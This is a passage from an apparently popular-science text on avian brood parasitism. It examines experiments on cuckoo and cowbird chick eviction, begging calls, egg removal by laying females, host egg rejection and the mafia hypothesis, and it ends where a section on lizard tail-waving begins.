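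However, the benefit among wrens depended on artificial timing. Gloag and colleagues added the cowbird eggs three days after incubation began so that all the chicks would hatch together. Without this delay, a cowbird in a wren nest often hatches first, and the wren chicks then starve or are trampled. Shiny cowbirds are therefore least likely to have living nestmates in wren nests, where nestmates would help them most. This makes it doubtful that wrens explain why shiny cowbirds have never evolved to evict. It doesn't affect the main result, that nestmates can help a chick in one host's nest and endanger it in another's.

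### What the labour does to the chick

The cowbird results can't be carried over to cuckoos, because a cuckoo chick has to work to get the nest to itself. Unlike a chick that shares the nest, one that evicts its nestmates has no rivals, but it has also done several days of heavy lifting. Researchers have separated these two effects by removing the nestmates for the chick.

Anderson and colleagues studied cuckoo chicks in great reed warbler nests in Hungary. They left 21 chicks to evict the host's eggs and removed the eggs from 17 other nests when the cuckoo hatched. Every chick in both groups ended up alone, so differences in growth would reflect only the work of eviction. The two groups grew equally well until eviction began. On days 3 to 8, the chicks spared the work were about 10 to 20 per cent heavier than the evictors. They were 2.4 grams heavier for their age on days 3 to 5 and 4.8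 grams heavier on days 6 to 8, when a typical evictor weighed about 35 grams.

From day 9, evictors and non-evictors did not differ detectably in mass. At the last weighing before they left the nest, evictors averaged 84.8 grams and non-evictors 85.6. Only seven chicks in each group reached that weighing, so the evictors could really have been as much as 8 grams lighter, nearly a tenth of their weight. Anderson and colleagues didn't follow the cuckoos after fledging, and they point out that birds that catch up quickly after a poor start can have weaker immune systems or learn less well as adults.

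Evicted eggs might attract predators to a nest. Predators took 8 of the 15 evictor nests that could be compared but only 3 of the 14 others. A difference this large could easily be chance (*p* = 0.13), but the sample is too small to support Anderson and colleagues' interpretation that eviction doesn't make nests more conspicuous. If the true rates were close to those observed, eviction would more than double the risk of predation, which would matter far more than a temporary loss of a few grams.

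Evicting nestmates had a larger effect on growth in redstart nests. In *The cost of virulence*, Grim and colleagues found that sparing cuckoo chicks this work improved their growth by about 20 to 30 per cent during the eviction period. Evictors again fledged at a similar weight, but took longer to reach it. The researchers put some evicted artificial eggs back in the nest, so some chicks probably worked harder than they would have in an ordinary nest.

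Lifting eggs uses energy and also makes chicks miss meals. Redstarts fed evicting chicks less often than chicks with nothing to evict, and they fed the chicks that worked hardest at evicting least. The chicks often seemed to ignore a parent that was offering them food. Missed meals might help to explain why evicting slowed growth less in great reed warbler nests. Honza and colleagues found that 63 per cent of the cuckoos in those nests evicted at night, when parents aren't bringing food, whereas 70 per cent of the cuckoos in reed warbler nests evicted by day. But the two growth experiments differed in too many other ways for this to be more than a guess.

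If each eviction slowed a chick's growth, chicks that evicted more eggs should grow more slowly. Anderson and colleagues instead found that chicks that evicted five eggs were about 8 grams heavier for their age than those that evicted two, three or four. They suspected that host parents able to lay large clutches are also good at finding food.

Medina, Hall and colleagues (2019), in *Experimental increase in eviction load does not impose a growth cost*, tested this by adding eggs to the nests of superb fairy-wrens, the main host of Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo in Australia. Because the researchers chose which clutches would be large, better parenting could no longer explain a difference in growth. The cuckoo chicks that evicted more eggs still grew faster. Medina and colleagues suggest that the chicks make up for the effort by begging more afterwards. If so, a chick's growth is a poor measure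 of how hard it worked, and hosts can't protect themselves just by laying more eggs.

### Cuckoos made to share

To find out what a cuckoo chick gains by evicting its nestmates, researchers have to keep it with nestmates it would normally evict. Hauber and Moskát (2008), in *Shared parental care is costly for nestlings of common cuckoos*, put single cuckoo chicks in nests with two great reed warbler chicks of the same age. These cuckoos grew more slowly than cuckoos that had a nest to themselves.

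Video recordings suggest part of the reason. In nests with three chicks, the cuckoo got less than a third of the feeds at four days old and about a third, an even share, by eight days. It therefore lacks the advantage that makes sharing worthwhile for a cowbird among phoebes, which takes much more than an even share. Mixed broods of cuckoos and great reed warblers got larger prey per visit than other broods, but not enough to make up the difference. Hauber and Moskát didn't measure how hard the chicks begged, so they couldn't tell whether the cuckoo lost out because it begged less effectively or because it used more energy begging.

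Some cuckoos in redstart nests share the nest because they have tried to evict their nestmates and failed. If these cuckoos do badly, the cause could be the wasted effort or an existing weakness, rather than sharing itself. Grim, Rutila and colleagues (2009) dealt with this problem in *Experimentally Constrained Virulence is Costly for Common Cuckoo Chicks*. They removed all the redstart eggs as soon as the cuckoo hatched, waited five days until the urge to evict had gone, and then put redstart chicks in with some of the cuckoos.

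None of the cuckoos had evicted anything, so the effort of eviction couldn't explain any difference between them. The cuckoos with nestmates got less food, grew less well and were less likely to fledge than those raised alone. Those that did fledge were older and lighter when they did so.

Rufous bush robins feed cuckoos in much the same way. Martín-Gálvez, Soler and colleagues (2005), in *Food acquisition by common cuckoo chicks in rufous bush robin nests*, presented parents with a cuckoo and a brood of their own chicks at the same time. The cuckoo got no more food than a single host chick did, and considerably less than a cuckoo gets when it is alone.

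Selection favours eviction if chicks that spend effort evicting their nestmates, and then have the nest to themselves, do better than chicks that share it. Researchers have measured both outcomes in redstart nests. Chicks that evicted their nestmates reached normal weight a little late, whereas chicks that shared the nest left it late and underweight, and fewer of them survived to leave it. This supports the conclusion in *The cost of virulence* that evicting nestmates harms a cuckoo much less than living with them.

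### Why redstart nests gave two answers

Later observations of redstarts seem to contradict the experiment. *The common redstart as a suitable model to study cuckoo-host coevolution* reports on 81 cuckoo chicks that hatched in Finnish nest boxes over 11 breeding seasons. Sixteen failed to evict all the host's young and grew up with the rest. Twelve of these 16 fledged (75 per cent), compared with 55 of the 65 raised alone (85 per cent). The difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers were surprised to find no clear disadvantage in sharing the nest.

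But failing to detect a disadvantage among 16 chicks is weak evidence that there isn't one. A rough 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from 13 percentage points in favour of sharing to 33 points against it, so the experimental result could also hold in these nests.

The lone cuckoos in the nest boxes had also usually evicted their nestmates themselves, whereas none of the cuckoos in the experiment had done any evicting. This would have narrowed the gap between lone and sharing cuckoos in the nest boxes. The sharing cuckoos there may also have had fairly few rivals, because an average of only 2.4 redstarts fledged alongside them, compared with 5.7 from nests without a cuckoo. Nobody had assigned the nest-box chicks to their groups, so the nests where eviction failed could have differed in other ways, such as the quality of the parents.

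Survival to fledging is also a crude measure, since a chick can fledge in poor condition. Kysučan, Samaš and Grim followed young cuckoos in south-eastern Finland after they left redstart nests. According to the British Ornithologists' Union, the cuckoos from mixed broods were lighter when they left the nest and started flying later, as in the experiment, but then caught up. The redstart chicks leave almost a week before the cuckoo. One parent goes with them, and the other stays behind and feeds only the cuckoo.

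Sharing a redstart nest therefore seems to hinder cuckoo chicks, though those that survive may recover. It is still uncertain whether fewer survive under natural conditions, and finding out would take many more than 16 mixed broods.

Some cuckoo chicks share the nest with young redstarts. Grim and colleagues regard this as a harmful by-product of nesting in holes, rather than a benefit to the cuckoo like the one a cowbird gets from young phoebes. Cuckoos in steeper-sided redstart nests start evicting later and succeed less often, which fits the idea that they share because they can't get the other chicks out.

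### How one chick gets a brood's worth of food

Reed warblers feed a single cuckoo chick at about the same rate as a brood of four of their own young, and they keep feeding it for longer. Eviction would harm the cuckoo if they brought it only as much food as they bring one of their own chicks.

A cuckoo chick's size alone doesn't explain how much reed warblers feed it. In 1998 Davies, Kilner and Noble replaced reed warbler broods with a single blackbird or song thrush chick, which is about as big as a cuckoo chick. The warblers fed it much less than they feed a cuckoo, and only about as much as they would feed one reed warbler chick.

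A cuckoo chick's voice is much more unusual than its size. A single reed warbler chick calls about 0.3 times a second, and a blackbird or thrush chick about once. A whole brood of reed warblers can make about 3.6 calls a second. One cuckoo chick makes about 5.6, and to a human ear it sounds like a nest full of hungry warblers.

Davies and colleagues then put a loudspeaker beside the blackbird or thrush chick. When it played the calls of a cuckoo or a reed warbler brood, the warblers fed the chick as often as they would feed a cuckoo. Any extra noise might have made the parents bring more food, so the researchers also played recordings at ordinary reed warbler nests. There, the calls of a cuckoo or a brood increased feeding, but those of a single warbler chick made no difference. This is much better evidence than a resemblance between two recordings, because the researchers changed the calls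 while keeping the chick the same.

In a 1999 follow-up, Kilner, Noble and Davies explained why the cuckoo needs to call so fast. Reed warblers decide how much food to bring by combining the number of open mouths they see with the calls they hear. The two signals together are a better guide to the chicks' hunger than either is alone. A lone cuckoo shows only one mouth, so it compensates by calling fast. Its begging gets it only about as much care as an ordinary brood receives, although some biologists had thought that parents found the begging irresistible.

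In the earlier model's terms, the cuckoo's call gives it a high *b*. With a *b* of 4, a lone chick already gets 86 per cent of the most food the parents could ever bring. Two nestmates would raise the total delivery to only 95 per cent, so the cuckoo would have to be more than 20 times as good as a host chick at winning food to get more with them than alone.

The call is also most useful to a chick that is alone. In a brood of four, a chick that called at the cuckoo's rate would do all the extra calling, while its nestmates ate much of the extra food. After eviction, the chick gets all the food its calls attract. Eviction and fast calling therefore make each other more useful, so it is hard to tell from living cuckoos which evolved first. Ancestral cuckoos may have begun evicting when their calls were ordinary, in which case they would have gained less from it than cuckoos do now. In the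 model, a chick with an ordinary call and no competitive advantage would still have gained from eviction, with 39 per cent alone against 26 per cent with nestmates.

Barn swallows respond to the call differently from reed warblers. Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care*, played cuckoo chicks' begging calls beside swallow nests in north-eastern China, where cuckoos only occasionally use swallows as hosts. They expected the swallows to bring more food, but males brought less than they did during silence or recordings of swallow chicks. Females also brought less when the recordings came from cuckoos in reed warbler nests, but not when they came from a cuckoo that swallows had raised.

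Tian and colleagues conclude that the call doesn't work on every host and that behaviour suited to common hosts may work badly on uncommon ones. This conclusion calls for caution because the recordings of swallow-reared cuckoos all came from one bird, taped on a phone, and the cuckoo recordings played more quietly than the swallow ones. Recordings of swallow chicks didn't make the females bring more food either, so a loudspeaker may be a poor way to imitate hunger at a swallow nest. The swallows also still had their own chicks, which a real cuckoo would have evicted. Cuckoos do sometimes fledge from swallow nests, so the call can't deter the parents completely.

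Other birds with no history of raising cuckoos have responded as Tian and colleagues had expected. Red-winged blackbirds in North America bring more food when they hear cuckoo calls. So *b* probably varies from host to host, as does the amount a cuckoo gains by being alone.

### Why the hatchling does the work

None of this explains why the blind hatchling does the evicting, rather than its mother or an older chick. Anderson and colleagues argue that hosts stop the mother from clearing the nest when she lays. She can take an egg or two, but if she left only her own, it would probably go cold, because hosts usually desert a nest that contains only a single foreign egg. Hosts seem much more willing to care for a lone chick. In the experiment with great reed warblers, the researchers removed all the host eggs at hatching, and the parents raised the lone cuckoos to a normal weight. A cuckoo can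 therefore safely have the nest to itself from about the day it hatches, but hardly any earlier.

Waiting until it is bigger to evict its nestmates also has drawbacks for the cuckoo chick. At four days old, a cuckoo with great reed warbler nestmates already gets less than an even share of the food. The nestmates are growing too, and a live chick is probably harder to lift over the rim than an egg. Among the Finnish redstart nests with precise dates, the cuckoo hatched before the host's eggs in 53 per cent and on the same day in another 33 per cent. A cuckoo that starts early therefore mostly has to remove eggs or newly hatched chicks.

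The mother might still come back on the day her egg hatched and clear the nest herself. Anderson and colleagues don't test this, but it doesn't look easy. A female may lay 10 to 20 eggs in a season, each in a different nest. The chick is already in the nest, but she would have to return to every one at about the right time without the hosts driving her off.

This argument relies mostly on elimination, but it also predicts that hosts should desert less often as the eggs get closer to hatching. Researchers could test this by removing all but one egg at different stages of incubation and recording when the parents stop abandoning the nest. If the parents readily accepted a single egg halfway through incubation, desertion would explain why the cuckoo mother doesn't clear the nest when she lays, but not why no adult cuckoo clears it a few days before the chick hatches.

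### Hosts that feed all their young evenly

The biologist Manuel Soler proposed that the host's way of raising chicks determines whether a parasite needs to evict its nestmates. Some birds, which Soler called clutch-size adjusters, lay about as many eggs as they can raise and share food evenly among the chicks, or even favour the ones in poor condition. Others, called brood reducers, lay more eggs than they can usually raise and feed the larger chicks first, so the smallest starve when food is short.

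A large, noisy parasite should do well among a brood reducer's chicks without evicting anyone, because the parents favour it. Among a clutch-size adjuster's chicks, begging harder wouldn't get it more food than the others, so it would have to evict them. If Soler is right, selection should favour eviction mainly in parasites of clutch-size adjusters.

An experiment on the rufous bush robin, a clutch-size adjuster, looks like good evidence for this. When Martín-Gálvez and colleagues gave the parents a cuckoo chick alongside their own brood, the cuckoo got as much food as one host chick. By contrast, great spotted cuckoos don't evict their nestmates, and markings inside their mouths lead their magpie hosts to feed them first.

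However, Moreno-Rueda, Soler and colleagues (2009), in *Brood Provisioning Rate and Food Allocation Rules According to Nestling Begging*, watched how the same species, also called the rufous-tailed scrub-robin, divides food among its own young. The parents favoured chicks that begged sooner, more intensely, closer to them and with their necks stretched higher, rather than sharing food evenly regardless of begging. Bigger chicks got a larger proportion because they begged more intensely, and the parents showed no sign of favouring size itself.

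This makes the cuckoo's failure in bush robin nests harder to explain. If begging harder brings a chick more food, a large cuckoo with a very fast call should have received more than an ordinary share. It may beg in the wrong way. The fast call seems to make parents bring more food to the nest as a whole, while posture affects which chick gets it. Cuckoos typically beg in a squat position, but Moreno-Rueda and colleagues found that bush robins feed the chicks that stretch. A cuckoo may therefore be very good at getting parents to bring food but no better than average at getting that food for itself.

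That would fit Soler's evidence without requiring parents to be even-handed. Chicks that evict their rivals gain nothing from being good at competing with them, so cuckoos may have lost that ability over the many thousands of generations since they began to evict. Their poor performance in mixed broods would then show why cuckoos still need to evict, but not why their ancestors started.

Equal feeding also isn't enough to favour eviction. In Gloag and colleagues' model, *c* is 1 when every chick gets the same share of food. With two host chicks in the nest and *m* at 0.5, a parasite then does better alone only if its *b* is above about 0.55. A parasite that the hosts barely responded to would do better staying with chicks whose begging brought in more food, even if the parents divided that food equally.

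Soler's hypothesis therefore needs to be tested on more than one host species. Researchers could put cuckoos in mixed broods of several clutch-size adjusters and several brood reducers, using hosts with chicks of similar size so that size doesn't decide the result. If Soler is right, the cuckoo should get more than an even share of the food only with the brood reducers, whereas if cuckoos are simply poor competitors, they should do badly with both. Size will probably be hard to leave out of the explanation, since shiny cowbirds won most of the food among wrens but lost it among mockingbirds.

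## Why do adult cuckoos take eggs, and why do hosts throw them out?

The cuckoo hatchling clears the nest by itself, so it isn't obvious why its mother takes one or two host eggs when she lays. It is also unclear why some hosts throw out foreign eggs while others incubate eggs that look nothing like their own.

### Why the female takes an egg

A female common cuckoo usually spends less than ten seconds at a host's nest. She has good reason to hurry, because hosts attack her. *Why cuckoos remove host eggs* counts 11 reports of dead females, most of them found below great reed warbler nests. According to the British Ornithologists' Union, cuckoos filmed at great reed warbler nests laid twice as fast when the hosts attacked, but every one of them still tried to take an egg, even though leaving the eggs alone would presumably have saved time.

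Biologists have proposed several reasons why a female cuckoo takes an egg from the host's nest. She might take it for food. Taking it might fool a host that counts its eggs. A smaller clutch might be easier to keep warm, which would help the cuckoo's egg hatch, or it might leave the cuckoo chick with fewer eggs to evict. She might be trying to remove another cuckoo's egg. Or handling an egg might somehow help her lay faster.

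Cuckoos do eat eggs. Lee and Jang, in *Clutch Destruction by Common Cuckoos (Cuculus canorus) During the Laying Stage*, describe a cuckoo at a parrotbill nest in June 2007 that swallowed two eggs, broke and ate a third and carried off the fourth. But that visit lasted 70 seconds, much longer than a cuckoo needs to lay. In films of cuckoos laying in Oriental reed warbler nests, many females picked up an egg and then dropped it before they flew away, which feeding doesn't explain.

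Nick Davies and Michael Brooke used model eggs in reed warbler nests to test whether cuckoos remove an egg so that hosts won't notice an extra one. If hosts do notice an extra egg, they should reject a foreign egg more often when it is added to the clutch than when it replaces one of theirs. Davies (1999), in *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts*, reports that these experiments, published in 1988, ruled out this explanation for egg removal.

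It is plausible that cuckoos remove rivals' eggs, since only one cuckoo chick can have the nest and a second female should therefore take the first female's egg. Davies combined the records of nests that already held a real or model cuckoo egg and found no significant tendency for cuckoos to pick out real ones. They did tend to take models that matched the host's eggs but not models that stood out, the reverse of what he expected. He wanted a larger sample. A later study gave its finding in its title, *Common cuckoo females are not choosy when removing an egg during parasitism* (2016).

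The idea that adult cuckoos remove eggs to spare the chick some work is now less convincing, because cuckoo chicks grew at least as well in fairy-wren nests with extra eggs as in nests without them. If the incubation idea is right, a cuckoo egg should hatch less often when it is added to a full clutch than when it replaces a host egg. That would be easy to test with real eggs, and the result might depend on the host's size.

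### Does biting an egg speed up laying?

*Egg laying behavior of common cuckoos (Cuculus canorus)* analysed 53 clear videos from Oriental reed warbler nests in China and proposed that pecking and biting eggs helps the female cuckoo to lay quickly. Egg removal would then be a by-product, because a cuckoo that already has an egg in her bill may fly off with it.

Longwu Wang and colleagues tested this in 2021 and reported their results in *Why cuckoos remove host eggs*. They filmed cuckoos laying in 16 empty nests, where there was no egg to bite, and in 19 nests with one to five host eggs. They also put soft blue sticks, about 7 centimetres long, in artificial nests half a metre from real ones, and got usable videos from 12 of the artificial nests. The cuckoos bit the stick every time and took it away four times.

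Laying took an average of 8.1 seconds in empty nests and 5.1 seconds in the others, whether the cuckoo had an egg or a stick to bite. The stick served as a control because it isn't food and taking it doesn't reduce the host's clutch, so neither food nor a smaller clutch can explain the shorter time. Cuckoos that took the stick were not detectably faster than those that only bit it, though a difference would have been hard to detect with 12 nests.

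Cuckoos were also faster when hosts were at the nest, taking about 6.9 seconds in empty nests and 4.6 seconds in nests with eggs. When hosts were away, cuckoos again took longer in empty nests, at 10.2 seconds against 7.0. But only 13 of the 47 layings happened without hosts, and the difference between the three kinds of nest wasn't significant in those. Wang and colleagues think that cuckoos can take longer when hosts aren't attacking them.

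Cuckoos could also take longer in empty nests because they are searching for eggs. They search even when a nest is empty, so a female that finds nothing to bite may spend a few seconds looking. This would delay her even if biting didn't help her lay, and a stick would end the search as well as an egg would. Testing cuckoos with an object they could see and touch but not grip would help to separate the two explanations. If biting itself matters, they should be slow with that object too.

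The experiment also measured only time. Two or three seconds could matter a lot to a bird under attack, but nobody has shown that cuckoos with something to bite suffer fewer injuries. Wang and colleagues don't know why biting should help, though they compare it to women clenching their fists in labour. They ask for tests on other hosts and other parasites. Jacobin cuckoos in India and great spotted cuckoos in Europe would be good candidates, because neither removes a host egg. If biting generally helps cuckoos lay quickly, those females should bite eggs and leave them in the nest.

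### Putting a strange egg in the nest

Biologists have learned more from model eggs about egg rejection by hosts than about egg removal by cuckoos. A researcher paints a model to match the host's eggs or to differ from them, puts it in a nest while the host is laying, and later checks whether the host has kept it, thrown it out or abandoned the nest. Because the researcher chooses which egg goes in each nest, a difference in the hosts' response can't be due to cuckoos choosing certain nests for certain eggs.

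Davies and Brooke used model eggs to find out what makes reed warblers reject an egg. The warblers rejected models that looked unlike their own eggs more often than models that matched. They rejected even a matching egg if it appeared before they had started their clutch, and they were more likely to reject one that arrived at dawn than one that arrived in the afternoon. They were also more likely to reject an egg if they had seen a stuffed cuckoo on the nest. Real cuckoos lay matching eggs, in the afternoon, after the host has begun to lay, and leave within seconds. The experiments therefore explain several details of how cuckoos lay, but they did not explain why cuckoos take an egg.

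Throwing out a cuckoo's egg can save the host's brood, but that doesn't prove rejection evolved for this reason. Better evidence comes from birds that cuckoos can't use, because they nest in holes that a laying cuckoo can't enter or because they feed their chicks on seeds. These species hardly ever reject odd eggs. If rejection were just a by-product of keeping the nest clean, we would expect these species to reject odd eggs too.

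The method has limits, because a bird that keeps a model egg may not have noticed it, or may have noticed it but been unable to lift it. Researchers have also used different models for different hosts, and Davies admits that nobody has standardised what counts as a non-matching egg.

### Cuckoos or other blackbirds?

Common blackbirds are harder to explain because they throw out foreign eggs at high rates, even though cuckoos rarely lay in their nests today. Blackbirds occasionally lay in each other's nests, so rejection may have evolved against other blackbirds, with the rejection of cuckoo eggs as a by-product. An earlier study of blackbirds and song thrushes favoured this view, partly because the birds had ejected about 20 to 40 per cent of eggs from other members of their own species.

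*Egg rejection in blackbirds Turdus merula* (Ruiz-Raya, Soler and colleagues, 2016) tested the two explanations against each other at 104 nests in Spain. The researchers put a model egg in each nest, resembling either a blackbird's egg or another species'. They also placed a dummy cuckoo, blackbird or turtle dove nearby, with the dove as a harmless control, and filmed the female to see how often she touched the eggs.

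| Question | If rejection evolved against cuckoos | If it evolved against blackbirds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which eggs do females recognise? | Mainly those of other species | Both kinds about equally, or blackbird eggs slightly less | Only those of other species |
| Which eggs do they eject? | Mainly those of other species | Both kinds about equally, or blackbird eggs slightly less | 80–100% of other species' eggs, under 13% of blackbird eggs |
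| When do they eject more? | After seeing a cuckoo | After seeing a blackbird | No detectable difference |
| Which dummy do they attack most? | Cuckoo | Blackbird | Cuckoo (46%), blackbird (17%), dove (6%) |

Three of the four results support the cuckoo explanation. The other prediction, that blackbirds would throw out more eggs after seeing an intruder, failed for both explanations. However, blackbirds already throw out nearly all other species' eggs, so seeing a cuckoo could hardly have made them throw out more.

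The comparison of ejection rates is less decisive than it looks, because another blackbird's egg is bound to be harder to spot than a different-looking one, whatever rejection evolved for. Ruiz-Raya and colleagues allowed for this by predicting that blackbirds might eject slightly fewer blackbird eggs, but how many fewer is a matter of judgement. Still, a defence that misses almost nine in ten of the eggs it evolved to stop would be a poor one. The females also touched blackbird models no more often than their own eggs, so they don't seem to have noticed the models.

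The attacks are also open to question, because cuckoos eat eggs as well as lay them, and a blackbird might attack one as a predator. The experiment had no dummy predator, but in earlier work blackbirds attacked dummy cuckoos in 49 per cent of cases and dummy predators in 33 per cent.

If cuckoos are the explanation, they must have laid in blackbird nests more often in the past. Ruiz-Raya and colleagues suggest that blackbirds became so good at rejecting eggs that cuckoos stopped using their nests, and that blackbirds have kept the habit because it does them little harm. The claim of little harm fits the experiment, in which there was no sign that blackbirds threw out their own eggs by mistake. The claim about the past is harder to check because nobody has found a line of cuckoos with eggs adapted to any thrush.

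### Hosts that keep the egg

The hedge sparrow lays plain blue eggs, yet it incubates the pale brown, heavily spotted eggs that cuckoos lay in its nest. Many other hosts also accept eggs unlike their own. Davies found that 15 of 58 cuckoo host species and 27 of 51 cowbird host species rejected less than a quarter of the model eggs that did not match their own.

One explanation for why these hosts accept the egg is evolutionary lag, meaning that rejection would benefit them but hasn't evolved yet. The other is equilibrium, meaning that rejection would do them more harm than good.

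Davies and his colleagues worked out when equilibrium should apply to reed warblers. An unparasitised nest has four eggs. A host that accepts a cuckoo's egg raises none of its own young. One that tries to reject a matching egg picks the wrong egg 30 per cent of the time, and then the cuckoo stays and the host again raises none. The other 70 per cent of the time it succeeds, but cracks half an egg on average, leaving 2.5 of its remaining three. It therefore saves an average of 0.7 × 2.5, or 1.75 eggs. A host that is prone to reject also makes mistakes in unparasitised nests, which reduces its average there from 4 eggs to about 3.6.

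If cuckoos parasitise a proportion *p* of nests, accepting is worth 4(1 − *p*) and rejecting is worth 3.6(1 − *p*) + 1.75*p*, so rejecting is better only when *p* is above about 0.19. Cuckoos parasitised 22 per cent of the nests at the Cambridgeshire study site in 1985, but only 9 per cent the next year and about 6 per cent across Britain. Reed warblers should therefore usually accept a matching egg, and they accepted 97 per cent of matching models. Parasitism is much more likely when a cuckoo has been on the nest, and warblers that had seen a stuffed cuckoo there rejected 56 per cent.

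Reed warblers also adjust their defences to the number of cuckoos. At Wicken Fen, the share of nests where they rejected non-matching model eggs fell from 75 to 25 per cent in about ten years as cuckoos declined. That is too fast for genetic change, so individual birds must have been responding to the risk. Thorogood and Davies (2013), in *Reed warbler hosts fine-tune their defenses*, found that egg rejection and attacks on cuckoos had fallen along with parasitism, which was down to 1 per cent of nests by 2012.

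This is good evidence that rejection has drawbacks for reed warblers, but it helps much less with hedge sparrows. A bird with plain blue eggs shouldn't often mistake a spotted brown one for its own. If mistakes happened 3 per cent of the time instead of 30, the same calculation would put the threshold at about 1.5 per cent of nests. Defending equilibrium here would require a different drawback. One candidate is that hosts learn what their eggs look like from their first clutch, so a young bird whose first nest contains a cuckoo's egg may accept such eggs for life. But that would only explain why some hedge sparrows accept them, when practically all do.

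### Parasites that punish

Amotz Zahavi, who proposed the handicap principle, suggested another drawback of throwing out eggs in 1979. Parasites might come back to check on their eggs and destroy the nests of hosts that had removed them. Biologists call this the mafia hypothesis.

It can't work for the common cuckoo. Suppose that a host raises *a* of its own young if it accepts and *r* if it rejects and goes unpunished. Parasites punish with probability *k*, and a punished host raises *w* young from a second attempt. Accepting is better when

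*a* > (1 − *k*)*r* + *kw*.

For hosts of the common cuckoo, *a* is zero, so they can't lose by rejecting. The idea is more promising for great spotted cuckoos and cowbirds, whose hosts can raise some of their own young as well. For example, if *a* is 3, *r* is 4 and *w* is 1.5, accepting is better once parasites punish more than 40 per cent of rejections.

Manuel Soler and colleagues published the first experimental evidence in 1995. They removed great spotted cuckoo eggs from magpie nests in Spain, and these nests suffered more predation than control nests where the eggs stayed. Soler told National Wildlife Federation's *Bullies of the Bird World* that predators had raided most of the experimental nests. But the team didn't control cuckoos' access to the nests, so the experiment couldn't show that cuckoos were the predators.

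Hoover and Robinson (2007), in *Retaliatory mafia behavior by a parasitic cowbird favors host acceptance*, dealt with this problem in a study of prothonotary warblers in Illinois, which nest in holes and accept cowbird eggs. They put nest boxes on greased poles to keep out other predators and controlled cowbirds' access with the size of the entrance. Cowbirds can get through a 44-millimetre hole but not a 32-millimetre one, while warblers can use both.

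| Treatment | Nests | Nests robbed |
|---|---|---|
| Cowbird eggs removed, cowbirds could return | 46 | 56% |
| No cowbird eggs laid, cowbirds could enter | 72 | 20% |
| Cowbird eggs left in, cowbirds could return | 32 | 6% |
| Cowbird eggs removed, cowbirds then shut out | 16 | 0% |
| Cowbirds shut out from the start | 16 | 0% |

Removing cowbird eggs can't by itself have made the warblers desert or destroy their clutches, because all 16 nests survived when the team removed the eggs and then kept cowbirds out. If each nest had faced a 56 per cent risk, the chance of all 16 surviving would have been about two in a million. Nests left open to cowbirds after the team removed the eggs produced 60 per cent fewer warblers than nests that kept their cowbird eggs, so warblers would have raised fewer young by rejecting them.

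It is less certain that the cowbirds were punishing the hosts. They also robbed 20 per cent of the nests where they had never laid, which Hoover and Robinson attribute to farming, in which a parasite destroys a clutch so that the host lays again and gives it another chance. If farming were the only cause, nests with no cowbird eggs should suffer similar losses whether or not they had once held some, and the difference between 56 and 20 per cent is much too large for chance. But cowbirds had already found every nest from which the team removed eggs, and they may never have found some of the unparasitised ones. Cowbirds that returned to nests they knew and wrecked any without a cowbird egg would produce the same difference.

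That rule would also benefit the cowbird directly. When 20 of the warblers that had lost their clutches nested again, cowbirds parasitised 85 per cent of the new nests, compared with 36 per cent of other nests at that time. So the behaviour might persist because it gives cowbirds new nests to parasitise, even if no host ever learned to accept an egg. It would still make rejection less likely to evolve. The mafia hypothesis could therefore correctly explain why hosts accept cowbird eggs, even if it is wrong about the function of the attacks.

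The punishment explanation also requires hosts that reject eggs. These warblers don't throw out cowbird eggs, so the cowbirds faced rejection only because researchers imposed it. *Plastic behaviors in hosts promote the emergence of retaliatory parasites* describes an older objection, that revenge takes effort and doesn't help the egg already lost. In its model, retaliation can evolve if hosts change their behaviour after an attack, because the parasite's later eggs then benefit. An obvious next experiment would test whether individual hosts that reject eggs become more likely to accept one after losing a clutch.

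Evidence from other populations gives the mafia hypothesis little support. Turner, Hauber and Reichard (2022), in *Twenty-two years of brood parasitism data do not support the mafia hypothesis*, used records of dark-eyed juncos in Virginia, where researchers had removed cowbird eggs from 116 nests and left them in 46. Nests were more likely to fledge young if the cowbird eggs had been removed. Only 5 of the 46 nests that kept them fledged any juncos, so juncos would have done worse by accepting the eggs than by rejecting them, even if cowbirds had punished rejection to some extent.

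Nobody had designed these removals as a test. Juncos usually nest on the ground, where rodents take many broods, and those losses could hide a modest amount of retaliation. The nest logs included six cases that looked like cowbird attacks, though some were at nests that had lost no cowbird egg. The National Wildlife Federation also reports that researchers failed to find punishment by great spotted cuckoos in Israel or common cuckoos in Japan. The result in Japan is what we would expect if hosts of common cuckoos have nothing to gain by giving in.

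### Why lag is hard to refute

Lag is an attractive explanation for the hedge sparrow because it doesn't require rejection to have a hidden drawback. But it can explain almost any host, since both accepting and rejecting foreign eggs can be put down to how long a species has had to evolve rejection. Turner and colleagues even suggest that cowbirds in Virginia may not punish juncos because the two species have lived together there for only about 50 years. That may be true, but unless somebody tests it separately, it is the kind of argument for saving a hypothesis that Gould and Lewontin complained about.

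A rough calculation shows how long a lag could last. Suppose a host never makes mistakes, rejecting saves 2.5 eggs in a parasitised nest, and offspring simply inherit the habit. If cuckoos parasitise 20 per cent of nests, rejection should spread from one bird in 10,000 to half the population in about 63 generations. If they parasitise 2 per cent, it should take about 730 generations. A rarely parasitised host might well accept eggs for a thousand years or more, but a heavily parasitised host should evolve to reject them much sooner.

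Even this limit applies only once the right mutation has appeared. Nobody knows how long that should take, so a defender of lag can always say it hasn't happened yet. Watching for change doesn't settle the matter either. Magpies in one part of Spain increased their rejection by 28 per cent in nine years as great spotted cuckoos became more common. That could be evolution, but the reed warblers showed that individual birds can also adjust quickly.

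The best tests date the contact between parasite and host independently of the host's behavior. Brown-headed cowbirds spread through North America over the past two centuries as people cleared the forests, so grassland birds have been hosts for much longer than forest birds. Davies describes an analysis by Hosoi and Rothstein that found stronger egg rejection in the old hosts than in the new ones. Rejection was also stronger in hosts that lost more young to cowbirds, but only among the old hosts. The equilibrium explanation alone wouldn't predict that difference.

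There is no comparable date for the hedge sparrow, so Davies proposes using genetics. Female common cuckoos belong to lines that each specialise in one host, and a line that took up its host recently should differ less from the others genetically. If the lag hypothesis is right, the youngest lines should have the least discriminating hosts and the worst-matched eggs. An old line of hedge sparrow cuckoos would be hard for the hypothesis to explain, because the hosts would have had plenty of time to evolve defences.

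## How the choice of test can decide the answer

A badly designed test can make even an explanation with clear predictions as hard to refute as evolutionary lag. If researchers set up an encounter in which only one of two effects can appear, they will find that effect or nothing, whatever the behaviour is for.

### Why lizards wave their tails

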